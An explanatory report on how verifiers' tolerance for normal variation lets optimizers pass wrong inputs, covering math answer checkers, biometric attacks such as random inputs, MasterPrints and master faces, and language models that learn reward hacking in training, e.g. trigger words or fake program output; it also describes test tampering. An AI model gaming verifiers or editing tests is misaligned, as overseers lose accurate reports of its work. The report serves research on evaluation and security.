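# How optimizing models exploit the tolerance that verifiers allow for normal variation

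## What verifiers tolerate, and why they must

A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an input. Examples include fingerprint readers, test suites for new code, and programs that mark a language model's answers to mathematics problems. Verification is difficult because a correct input can take many forms. If the answer key lists "1/2" and the marking program compares strings character by character, it will reject "0.5", even though the two numbers are equal.

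Designers therefore build in some tolerance, letting the program round numbers, ignore spaces, or treat two notations as the same. But a verifier lenient enough to pass all honest work usually passes some work that it should fail. This often matters little when the work comes from people or models that are simply trying to get the answer right, but it can matter much more when the work comes from a model that training pushes towards whatever passes.

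### What strictness costs

Commonly used checkers make the "1/2" mistake, and others like it, surprisingly often. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so any rejection by a checker is a proven mistake. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites, counting only the kinds of rewriting that each is supposed to handle.

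Hard algebra caused few of the failures. The two lowest figures come from two settings of one library, Math-Verify. Under its default setting, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures. The library accepted a typeset one half but rejected the same one half with a full stop after it. The checker that scored 87.3% never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on the other 12.7%. The best performer, at 95.2%, still rejected about a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals, as in the opening example.

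Xin's rewrites are artificial, and real models do not produce all of them equally often. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong open reasoning model. They used GPT-4o, whose judgement they had compared with that of human markers, to decide which answers were right. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 14% of the right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set of problems. The share of right answers rejected rose as the models became stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down.

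Such rejections can distort a whole ranking. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company regraded all 3,751 entries in its public ranking of language models with Math-Verify, a more tolerant checker. Scores on the hard mathematics problems rose by 4.66 points on average. The DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put the final answer in a typeset box that the old checker could not read. Math-Verify is the library that did so poorly in Xin's audit, which suggests that the old checker was even worse.

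One of the old program's faults was that it rejected 0.333333 when the answer key had 1/3. Most teachers would accept that answer, but 0.333333 is not exactly 1/3, and a rule that accepts it by comparing numbers to six decimal places will also accept 0.3333332. Some designers put such allowances in words. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) instructs its language-model grader to accept answers that agree after rounding to two decimal places, so that 2.909 passes for 32/11, and to disregard units, so that 16 passes for 16 km. The grading prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) states that "1/2" and "0.5" are equivalent.

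One could try to avoid the problem by asking only questions whose answers have a single, easily parsed form, as some benchmarks roughly do. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects that this limits the range of problems one can set, and proposes using a language model to grade answers instead. That reintroduces tolerance through the model's judgement, which is harder to inspect than a rounding rule.

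### Region and margin

The *acceptance region* of a verifier is the set of all inputs that it accepts, whether or not anyone has yet submitted them. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, give a formal version for a matcher f that works on n measurements of a person, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

A_f = { x ∈ [0,1]ⁿ : f(x) = +1 }

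Here x is one list of measurements and +1 means "accept". The definition doesn't refer to people, fingers or faces, so the region includes any list of numbers that the matcher accepts, even one that no human body could produce.

The *acceptance margin* is the part of the region that exists because the verifier allows for *benign variation*, meaning differences between inputs that should all pass, such as sensor noise, rounding, notation or phrasing. Much of what lies in the margin deserves to pass, such as "0.5" for "1/2", but some of it does not. One of the four checkers in Xin's audit accepts any number within one part in ten thousand of the answer key. If the key is 10,000, it accepts 10,001, which is wrong if the problem was to count something. When Xin submitted answers that were off by one, this checker rejected all of them for keys below 10,000 and accepted all of them for keys of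 10,000 or more.

A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it passes something that should fail, and a *false rejection* when it fails something that should pass. Some false acceptances come from incomplete checks rather than a deliberate margin. For example, a test suite that never tries a negative number will pass a program that breaks on negative numbers. Training rewards a model for false acceptances from either source, so the same studies often cover both.

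In papers on answer checkers, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that earns a reward. Papers on safety classifiers, which screen a language model's conversations for dangerous content, use the term for the opposite error, a harmless request that gets blocked, because a "positive" there is an alarm. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 26.05% on a set of difficult chemistry questions, meaning that the classifiers blocked about a quarter of these harmless questions. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses the term the same way. Below, a blocked harmless request is called a false rejection, and a harmful request that gets through is called a false acceptance.

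### Two bell curves

Many verifiers compute a score and compare it with a *threshold*, the score at which the verdict switches from rejection to acceptance. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a United States government standard for checking who is logging in, explains that a fingerprint or face matcher needs a threshold because readings of the same person vary with sensor noise and with how the person presents the finger or face.

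Suppose that genuine inputs score 5 on average and impostors 0, and that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation 1. Put the threshold at 3. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the two error rates are:

false rejection rate = Φ(3 − 5) = Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%

false acceptance rate = 1 − Φ(3 − 0) = 1 − Φ(3) ≈ 0.135%

So the verifier rejects about one genuine input in 44 and accepts about one impostor in 741. A different threshold would change both rates (at 2.5, both are 0.62%). The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the pair of rates for every threshold, showing all the trade-offs between the two errors that a given scoring method allows.

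The example also shows how much tolerating normal variation increases false acceptances. If genuine inputs did not vary, each would score exactly 5 and the threshold could be set there. An impostor scores 5 or higher about once in 3.5 million attempts. Lowering the threshold to 3, only to accept genuine inputs that happen to score low, makes false acceptances about 4,700 times as frequent. Nearly all the impostors accepted at the lower threshold score between 3 and 5.

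The 0.135% figure measures how often an impostor drawn from that bell curve lands in the acceptance region. It does not measure how hard the region is to find for someone who draws from elsewhere, or who draws many times and learns from the results. NIST requires matchers to accept at most one impostor in 10,000, and specifies that this rate refers to "zero-effort" attempts, in which impostors do not try to imitate anyone. The same document limits the use of biometrics partly because the rate does not account for active impersonation.

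### Two kinds of searcher

One kind of searcher is a person who deliberately probes a verifier to fool it. The attacker Zhao and colleagues consider, for example, bypasses the camera or touchscreen and submits data straight to the matcher, looking for one input that it accepts.

The other kind is a *policy*, the model that someone trains or selects to obtain a verifier's approval. A policy need not mean anything. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, the verifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with better rewards than the rest of the group become more probable. A common measure of "better than the rest" is the *group-relative advantage*, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For answer i with reward rᵢ it is

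Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an answer's advantage as entirely a matter of its value relative to other answers to the same prompt. If two answers in a group of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the group.

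With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage of a passing answer is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of the group that passes, so rarer successes get a stronger push. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question; if only one passed, its advantage would be +7.94. This is desirable when that answer is a correct solution to a hard problem. But the formula uses only the verifier's reward, so a single wrong answer that the verifier accepted would get the same +7.94. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that this kind of training makes a model more likely to succeed than the model it started from, where "success" means earning the reward.

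Selection can have some of the same effect without any training. In *best-of-N selection*, one draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. In the two-curve example, if we draw 1,000 independent impostors, the chance that at least one scores above 3 is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, even though the error rate per input is still 0.135%. When any do, the procedure returns the highest-scoring one.

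In both cases the verifier's score is a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the score a perfect verifier would give, and *reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward.

Whether a policy can do this depends on the kind of mistake the verifier makes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors. An error is *random* if, given whether the answer is right, it does not depend on the answer's content. If a verifier passes one in ten wrong answers at random, no phrase or format improves a wrong answer's chances, so the policy has nothing to learn and the error rate stays constant during training. A *systematic* error depends on some property of the input, such as when the verifier passes wrong answers that contain a certain keyword or are close to the right number. A policy can learn to produce or avoid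 that property, which changes the error rate during training.

A policy that loses rewards over a final full stop can learn to leave it out, which may be harmless. It is more worrying when a verifier accepts 10,001 as 10,000. This case is fairly typical of margins, because a tolerance is usually a rule about what the input contains, and such a rule gives the same verdict each time. Sensors are a mixed case, since their noise differs from one reading to the next. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, conclude from 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

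### Margin and tampering

Everything so far concerns inputs that an intact verifier accepts. A coding model can also pass by changing the expected results in the test file or overwriting the grader. This is *tampering*, which falls outside this report's subject because it replaces the verifier rather than exploiting its tolerance.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking: "reward gaming", in which an agent exploits a reward function that is wrong somewhere, and "reward tampering", in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. The distinction matters in practice because a more accurate verifier helps against gaming but does nothing against an agent that can edit the verifier. Preventing such edits requires protecting the software and hardware. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*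 (2019) describes the central case of tampering as an agent altering the source code of the program that computes its reward, or altering that program's output.

Researchers who want to detect tampering therefore look more at what the model did to the files than at what it submitted. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses a separate audit to find changes to the test files and counts every change as reward hacking, even when the model's answer was correct. It does not count reading the tests without editing them.

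The line is not perfectly sharp. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the reward and the constraints of the environment jointly specify a task, so one can often describe an exploit as a fault in either. In Super Mario World, an example in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, write in a higher score by playing. An untouched copy of the game would accept that sequence of moves every time, so the sequence seems to belong to the acceptance region. It is better to class it as tampering, because the fix is to isolate the code that keeps the score, and changing what the game tolerates would not help.

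## Why biometric matchers accept more than their error rates suggest

No two scans of the same finger are identical. Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey (2019), in *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation*, attribute the differences to finger pressure, finger angle, moisture and sweat. Image-processing software then shifts the points where ridges end or fork by a few pixels or rotates them by a few degrees. Fingerprint matchers therefore accept a scan that approximately matches the stored one. When Joshi and colleagues built a matcher that required exact agreement on several features, it rejected 35% of the scans from enrolled people.

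Manufacturers usually report a false acceptance rate to describe what this margin lets through. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the rules for an industry scheme that certifies fingerprint and face readers. To measure the rate, a laboratory records volunteers using the device, compares each volunteer's recordings with other volunteers' stored data, and counts the matches. Like the zero-effort rate that NIST specifies, the result covers only people presenting their own finger or face, and the alliance warns that it provides no information about a dedicated attack.

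Laboratories test readers against ordinary impostors and, separately, against fourteen kinds of fake. At the strictest level for fingerprint and face readers in login devices, a reader may accept at most 0.01% of ordinary impostors but up to 7% of the fakes of any one kind. The 7% limit covers only the kinds of fake that the laboratory chose to make.

### The volume of the region

An attacker who can send data straight to the matcher doesn't need a finger or a fake. Zhao and colleagues measure how easily such an attacker gets in by the volume of the acceptance region. The possible lists of n measurements, each between 0 and 1, fill an n-dimensional cube with a volume of 1. If the attacker picks a list uniformly at random, the chance that it passes is exactly the volume of the region:

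Vol(A_f) = Pr[f(x) = +1], with x drawn uniformly from [0,1]ⁿ

In the simplest example, the matcher uses one measurement between 0 and 1. Suppose all the account owner's samples lie below 0.5, everyone else's lie above it, and the matcher accepts anything below 0.5. It never rejects the owner or accepts another person, so both error rates are zero. But it accepts half the interval, so an attacker who submits a number picked at random passes half the time. The error rates don't reflect this because they depend only on samples from people, not on random numbers.

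Real matchers use many more measurements, so the owner's samples fill a much smaller share of the cube. If the samples span at most half the range on each of n measurements, they occupy at most 2⁻ⁿ of the cube. For the 27 measurements that Zhao and colleagues take from a touchscreen swipe, 2⁻ⁿ is about one part in 134 million. In their face data, which has 512 measurements, a person's samples occupied on average about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the cube. Random guessing would almost never succeed against a matcher whose acceptance region fitted closely around those samples.

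### Random inputs against sixteen systems

Zhao and colleagues tested whether real acceptance regions fit that closely. They rebuilt authentication systems for gait (30 people, 562 measurements), touchscreen swipes (35 people, 27 measurements), faces (100 people, 512 measurements) and voices (118 people, 1,024 measurements). For each, they tried four kinds of classifier: a linear support vector machine, which separates the owner from everyone else with a flat boundary; a radial support vector machine, which can curve the boundary; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; and a neural network.

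For each person, they trained the classifier on that person's samples and a roughly equal number from other people. They set the threshold as close as they could to the *equal error rate*, where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, and then submitted a million random lists. The table shows the average share of random lists that each system accepted, with its false acceptance rate for real people in brackets.

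| | Linear support vector machine | Radial support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 24% (16%) | 18% (14%) | 3% (9%) | 20% (21.5%) |
| Touch | 49% (32.5%) | 41% (26.5%) | 23% (21%) | 30% (32.5%) |
| Face | 15% (5%) | 1% (4%) | 78% (3%) | 10% (9.5%) |
| Voice | 8% (3%) | 0% (2%) | 1% (4%) | 8% (11.5%) |

In 9 of the 16 systems, random lists were accepted more often than real impostors. The face system with a random forest was the worst. It accepted 3% of impostors and 78% of random lists, so an attacker would need fewer than two tries on average. That result is an outlier, and some of the other differences are small. The touch systems were also poor even before this test, because they classified each swipe separately. But the linear classifiers for faces and voices had respectable error rates and still accepted random lists about three times as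 often as impostors.

Acceptance rates also vary widely between users. The voice system with a random forest accepted 1% of random lists on average, but it accepted nearly all of them for one user. It accepted 55% for another, although that user's equal error rate was 3%.

When Zhao and colleagues made the threshold stricter, the share of random lists accepted hardly changed for both kinds of support vector machine and some of the neural networks. It fell sharply only for the random forests. The researchers suggest this is because the individual trees, having trained on different samples, give conflicting results in parts of the cube where nobody's samples lie.

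### Empty space

Those empty parts explain most of the result. Training penalizes a classifier only for mistakes on the examples it receives, and none of those examples come from the empty parts. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this by dividing the range of one measurement from the face data into 100 bins. The owner's samples filled 35 bins, other people's filled 50, and 24 contained neither (some bins contained both). Training doesn't penalize the classifier for accepting or rejecting anything in those 24 bins. With 512 such measurements, almost the entire cube is empty, and the boundary between acceptance and rejection has to run through that empty space somewhere.

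Most of the accepted region is therefore not an acceptance margin in the strict sense. A classifier needs some slack around the samples it has seen, or it would reject the owner's next scan. But in the face data, the owner's samples fill less than 10⁻⁹⁷ of the cube and the random forest accepted 78% of it, so hardly any of the accepted region can be there to accommodate changes in the owner's face. The designers left something unchecked, as with a test suite that never tries a negative number.

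Normal variation still affects the size of the acceptance region. In a simulation with 50 artificial users, Zhao and colleagues made one user's samples more variable. With all four classifiers, that user's acceptance region grew to fill nearly the whole cube, but the user's false acceptance rate rose only slightly. Making everyone else's samples more variable shrank the region, because the examples of what to reject then covered more of the space.

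They propose filling the empty space with training examples. For each owner, they generated artificial lists of values, mostly near the ends of each measurement's range, and trained the classifier to reject them. These lists made up a third of the training data. The share of random inputs accepted fell to virtually zero in six systems (a seventh was already there), and the face system with a random forest went from 78% to zero with its error rate still at 3%. Random inputs now passed less often than impostors in 14 of the 16 systems according to the paper's table of results, though its introduction gives the number as 15. The two exceptions in the table were linear classifiers, one for faces and one for voices.

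The treatment reduced accuracy only slightly. The false acceptance rate for real people stayed the same or fell in 13 systems, and the largest increase was from 32.5% to 37.5%, in the neural network for touch.

The treatment gave only limited protection, however. Zhao and colleagues had also tried raw inputs, such as images of randomly coloured pixels, which the system converts into measurements itself. The linear face classifier accepted 12% of these images before the treatment and 14% after it. The measurements from such images lie in a tiny part of the cube, which the artificial lists almost never reached. Acceptance fell to 3% or less in every system tested this way only after the researchers also added random raw inputs to the training data. So each set of artificial examples protected roughly the area it came from. The experiments do not show how well the retrained systems would resist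 someone who searches for inputs they still accept.

Some matchers avoid the empty-space problem by accepting a new scan only if it is close enough to a stored template. A random list is almost certain to be too far away. In the simulated data, a matcher of this kind accepted almost no random lists, though its equal error rate was higher. Getting past such a matcher requires searching among inputs that resemble real fingerprints or faces.

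### Repeated attempts

A rate per attempt also has to be read together with the number of attempts. If each try passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N tries passes is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

This calculation gave 74% for a thousand impostors in the two-bell-curve example, where p is 0.135%. With five tries, the chance of at least one success would be only 0.7%.

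The FIDO Alliance applies the same formula to phones that accept any of several enrolled fingers, since each extra finger gives an impostor another chance. To keep the overall false accept rate within 1 in 10,000, a phone with five enrolled fingers needs a rate of about 1 in 50,000 for each finger. Its rules for remote identity checks by face allow at most five attempts.

NIST limits both the false acceptance rate, to 1 in 10,000, and the number of failed attempts. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that the rate must hold for all demographic groups and is ten times stricter than the previous requirement. After five consecutive failures, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try, and after 50 it must disable biometric login. These thresholds rise to 10 and 100 if the system has defences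 against fakes that meet NIST's requirements. NIST also permits biometrics only in combination with a physical device, so an impostor who fools the matcher still needs the victim's phone or security key.

At the maximum permitted false acceptance rate of 0.01% per try, the chance that at least one ordinary impostor is accepted is about 0.05% in five independent tries and 0.5% in fifty. One person presenting the same finger fifty times would have a lower chance, because those tries are not independent.

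These limits reduce N but do not change p, the chance that an input someone actually submits will pass. If p is 78%, the average for random lists in the worst face system, two tries are enough 95% of the time.

### Fingerprints that match many people

*DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes two advantages that phones offer a searcher. A small sensor captures only part of a fingerprint, which is less distinctive than the whole. Because people never place a finger in quite the same position, the phone also stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a scan that matches any of them.

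This can work even with ordinary prints. Joshi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Roy and others examined 8,220 partial prints cropped from full ones. Roy's group found 1,203 that each matched at least 4% of the other people in the collection, and called such a print a *MasterPrint*. The best five together matched 65.2% of the people in that collection. In another collection, recorded with the type of sensor that phones use, a set of five matched 26.46%. NIST allows five failed attempts before the delays begin, which is enough to try every print in such a set.

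Bontrager and colleagues searched for synthetic images that would match more people, and tested them on 360 people whose prints had not been used in the search. Each person had 12 stored partial prints. The matcher's threshold corresponded to a nominal false acceptance rate of 0.1% per comparison. On the same test collection, one synthetic print matched 8.61% of the people and another matched 22.50%. The first was derived from a set of inked fingerprints, and the second from sensor scans like those in the test.

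Comparing 22.50% with 0.1% exaggerates the effect, because the nominal rate applies to one comparison and there were twelve comparisons per person. If the twelve comparisons were independent, an ordinary print would match about 1.2% of people by chance (1 − 0.999¹²). The synthetic prints therefore matched roughly 7 and 19 times as many people as expected by chance, which is still a large effect for a single image submitted once.

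The effect was much weaker at a stricter setting, with a nominal rate of 0.01%. Of the two prints optimized for that setting, one matched one person out of 360 and the other matched four, compared with about 0.4 expected by chance. Results also varied on two other matchers that the search had not used. At the 0.1% setting, the share of people the synthetic prints matched on these matchers ranged from 0.83%, which is no better than chance, to 23.06%.

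NIST now requires the 0.01% rate, which Bontrager and colleagues considered an unlikely setting in 2017 because it would inconvenience genuine users. The FIDO Alliance's test is stricter because it counts whole login attempts, including the extra chances created by storing several prints. A reader that meets these standards is probably much less exposed to this particular search than the 22.50% figure suggests, though someone may find a better search.

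### The dispute over master faces

*Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) reports that a single synthetic face can match more than 20% of the people in a standard collection of photographs, and more than 32% for three-dimensional face data. One might have expected faces to be harder to counterfeit in bulk than partial fingerprints, because a photograph of a whole face contains more information.

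A face matcher converts each photograph into a template, a list of numbers, and accepts two photographs as the same person if their templates are close. According to *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021), templates are not spread evenly, and those of many different people cluster in some areas. A face whose template falls in the middle of a cluster can therefore match many of them. In one test, such a face raised the false acceptance rate from 3.3% to 34.7%, and the effect generally survived printing the face on paper or showing it on a screen.

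That was a favourable case, because the search had used the same matcher. Nguyen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the master face did better than ordinary impostors. When they tested on the matcher used in the search and on other people from the same photograph collection, 9 of 12 attacks succeeded. When the matcher's design, its training data and the test photographs all differed from those used in the search, only 1 of 48 did. Their thresholds were also loose by current standards, with ordinary false acceptance rates between 0.3% and 14.3%.

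Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested images published by two earlier groups on six newer face matchers from 2019 to 2021. One of those groups had reported matches with 17–22% of people at a nominal false match rate of 0.1%. On the newer matchers, at the same nominal rate, the published images matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, and their similarity scores were much like those of ordinary impostors. The images did no better on a photograph collection that both groups had used in their searches. This suggests that the images worked more because of peculiarities of the older matchers than because of anything the people had in common.

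Terhörst and colleagues also argue that the problem should shrink as matchers improve. If a matcher separated all identities perfectly, the number of people it could tell apart would grow exponentially with the length of the template. The number that one face could match would grow only polynomially, so it would soon be a negligible share of the total. They calculated this for templates of 3 to 10 numbers and extrapolated to the 128 or 512 that real matchers use. But assuming perfect separation rules out the crowding that Nguyen and colleagues say causes master faces, so the argument describes an ideal that real matchers may not approach.

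Terhörst and colleagues tested old images on new matchers but did not use those matchers to search for new images. They accept that a matcher might still be vulnerable to a search aimed at it specifically. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports that ten synthetic faces matched about 57–58% of 2,500 people who were not used to create them, compared with 60–66% of those who were. This is good evidence that such faces can carry over to new people, but the failure Terhörst and colleagues found was in carrying over to new matchers.

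A matcher's false acceptance rate doesn't account for attackers who can practise on the same matcher before trying the real target. Many organizations rent face recognition from a commercial provider, and anyone can buy access to the same service. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik and Hwang (2026) found that such an attacker, with 5 to 30 tries at the real target, succeeds 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as the false acceptance rate predicts.

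The absolute risk remains small. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, at least one of thirty ordinary tries succeeds about 0.3% of the time, and the largest multiple that Paik and Hwang found at that rate, 8.17, would raise this to less than 2.5%. But the result reopens a question that the retests had seemed to settle. It also exposes a weakness in attempt limits, which count tries against the target but not the attacker's earlier practice on a paid account.

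## How a model in training finds what a verifier wrongly accepts

The training algorithm makes any output that passes the verifier more probable, including outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts. A model can therefore learn to produce these outputs without planning to, whereas an attacker has to search for inputs that a face matcher wrongly accepts.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem. One is right, one is wrong but the verifier accepts it, and the verifier rejects the other two, which are also wrong. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives these group-relative advantages:

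| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong but accepted | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 |

When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the training update reinforces it as strongly as a right one. Rarer successes are reinforced more strongly, so wrongly accepted answers are reinforced most on hard problems, where right answers are rare.

Suppose training continues until all four answers pass, even though two are wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so learning stops, and the training log shows a perfect score.

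Until then, equal advantages do not keep the balance between right and wrong answers fixed. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give a formula for the simplest case, where the model's probabilities on one problem can change without affecting any other problem. If a and b are the probabilities of two accepted answers, and V is the total probability of passing, then

d/dt log(a/b) ∝ (a − b)(1 − V)

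Training reinforces the more common answer more often, so its share grows relative to the rarer one. A wrong answer that is easier to produce than the right one can therefore become more frequent, though this effect fades as V approaches 1.

Real test suites can produce groups in which only wrong answers pass. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small coding models on short Python problems and rewarded any program that passed the roughly three original tests for its problem. Zhang then ran the programs through about a hundred extra tests per problem. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests. But in the most closely audited model, only 48% of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones had bugs. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

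### Random errors and the quantity J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when a verifier's errors are random. Their theory depends on one number:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A verifier with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10% passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. J is the difference between these two pass rates, 0.7. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts answers at random.

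Let p be the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly. In the simplest version of the theory, p changes during training as follows, where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If it is 0, training has no direction, and if it is below 0, wrong answers take over. As long as J stays positive, verifier errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

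To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test results. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training. After two passes through the training problems, it solved 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% with J at 0.7, 13.4% with J at 0, and 0.16% with J at −0.1. These results went in the predicted direction, but the experiment was too short to tell whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

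Even here, the result depends on more than J. With J at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false rejections but only 14.6% when they were all false acceptances. The σ in the formula may explain the difference, because it gives a reward more weight when rewards are rare. For a model that is right 12.8% of the time, σ starts at about 0.19 with only false rejections and 0.44 with only false acceptances, so learning should start more than twice as fast in the first case. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same ordering for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose average score on six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 46.8 with a 10% false acceptance rate but only to 47.8 with a 10% false rejection rate.

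Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a standard mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But they also report that a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

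The theory has a deeper problem with systematic errors, because it treats the two error rates as fixed properties of the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word and makes no other mistakes. If 1% of the model's wrong answers contain the word at first, J is 0.99 and the theory predicts almost perfect training. But if the model is right 20% of the time, an answer without the word passes about 20% of the time and an answer with it always passes, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, the false acceptance rate is 100%, J is 0 and the model stops learning. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change over time, but then J gives only the direction of learning at one moment, and a high J at the start doesn't guarantee that the model will keep improving.

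### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding known errors to a perfect verifier. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a computer can check every answer exactly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which both got about a fifth of the sums right before training. At each of 500 training steps, each model wrote four answers to each of 64 new sums.

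The table shows how often the trained models were right on a separate set of 500 sums.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
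| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three kinds. In a *delay*, the true reward rises more slowly than with a perfect verifier but ends up at a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls, often to almost nothing. Random errors and systematic false rejections caused delays, which can be long. OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind after training with 50% random false rejections. Only systematic false acceptances caused plateaus and collapses. The researchers found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model.

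Systematic false rejections did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both models still had to get the sum right to earn a reward, so their arithmetic kept improving.

The two trigger words had very different effects because of what the models wrote with them. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" usually still solved the problem in the ordinary way, and training stalled once nearly every answer contained the word and passed. When a model learned to write "python", it also learned to add a short program followed by a made-up output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The verifier rewarded these answers, so the model stopped writing the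 step-by-step working that would have produced the right number.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They compute every answer's advantage using a perfect verifier, then average over the answers that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of answers containing trigger t, and A*(y) is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give answer y. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +1/3, while a phrase that appears only in one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of −1.

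They then trained OLMo3-7B about sixty times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
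| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct working. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions without giving an answer. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly did no harm. Right answers did not reinforce them, and they became rarer during training even though the verifier would have rewarded every use.

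A trigger has no effect if the model never writes it. When the researchers repeated the "python" experiment with a model already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote the word and learned almost as if the verifier were perfect, even though the acceptance region contained the same flaw. The harm therefore depends on what the model already tends to write as well as on the verifier, and the initial false acceptance rate predicts it poorly. In one comparison, accepting a smaller range of wrong numbers did more damage than accepting a larger one, and triggers that worked only some of the time did less damage than triggers that always worked.

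When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued mostly recovered and seemed only to have been delayed. The "python" run still collapsed, but more slowly, and they had to use the perfect verifier at every second step to prevent the collapse.

Even then, most models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, which satisfied both verifiers. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer, so the advantages computed from its rewards were all zero, and the model learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier. Using a perfect verifier for only some steps is helpful when one exists but is impractical to run at every step, though many tasks have no perfect verifier.

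### Padding an explanation

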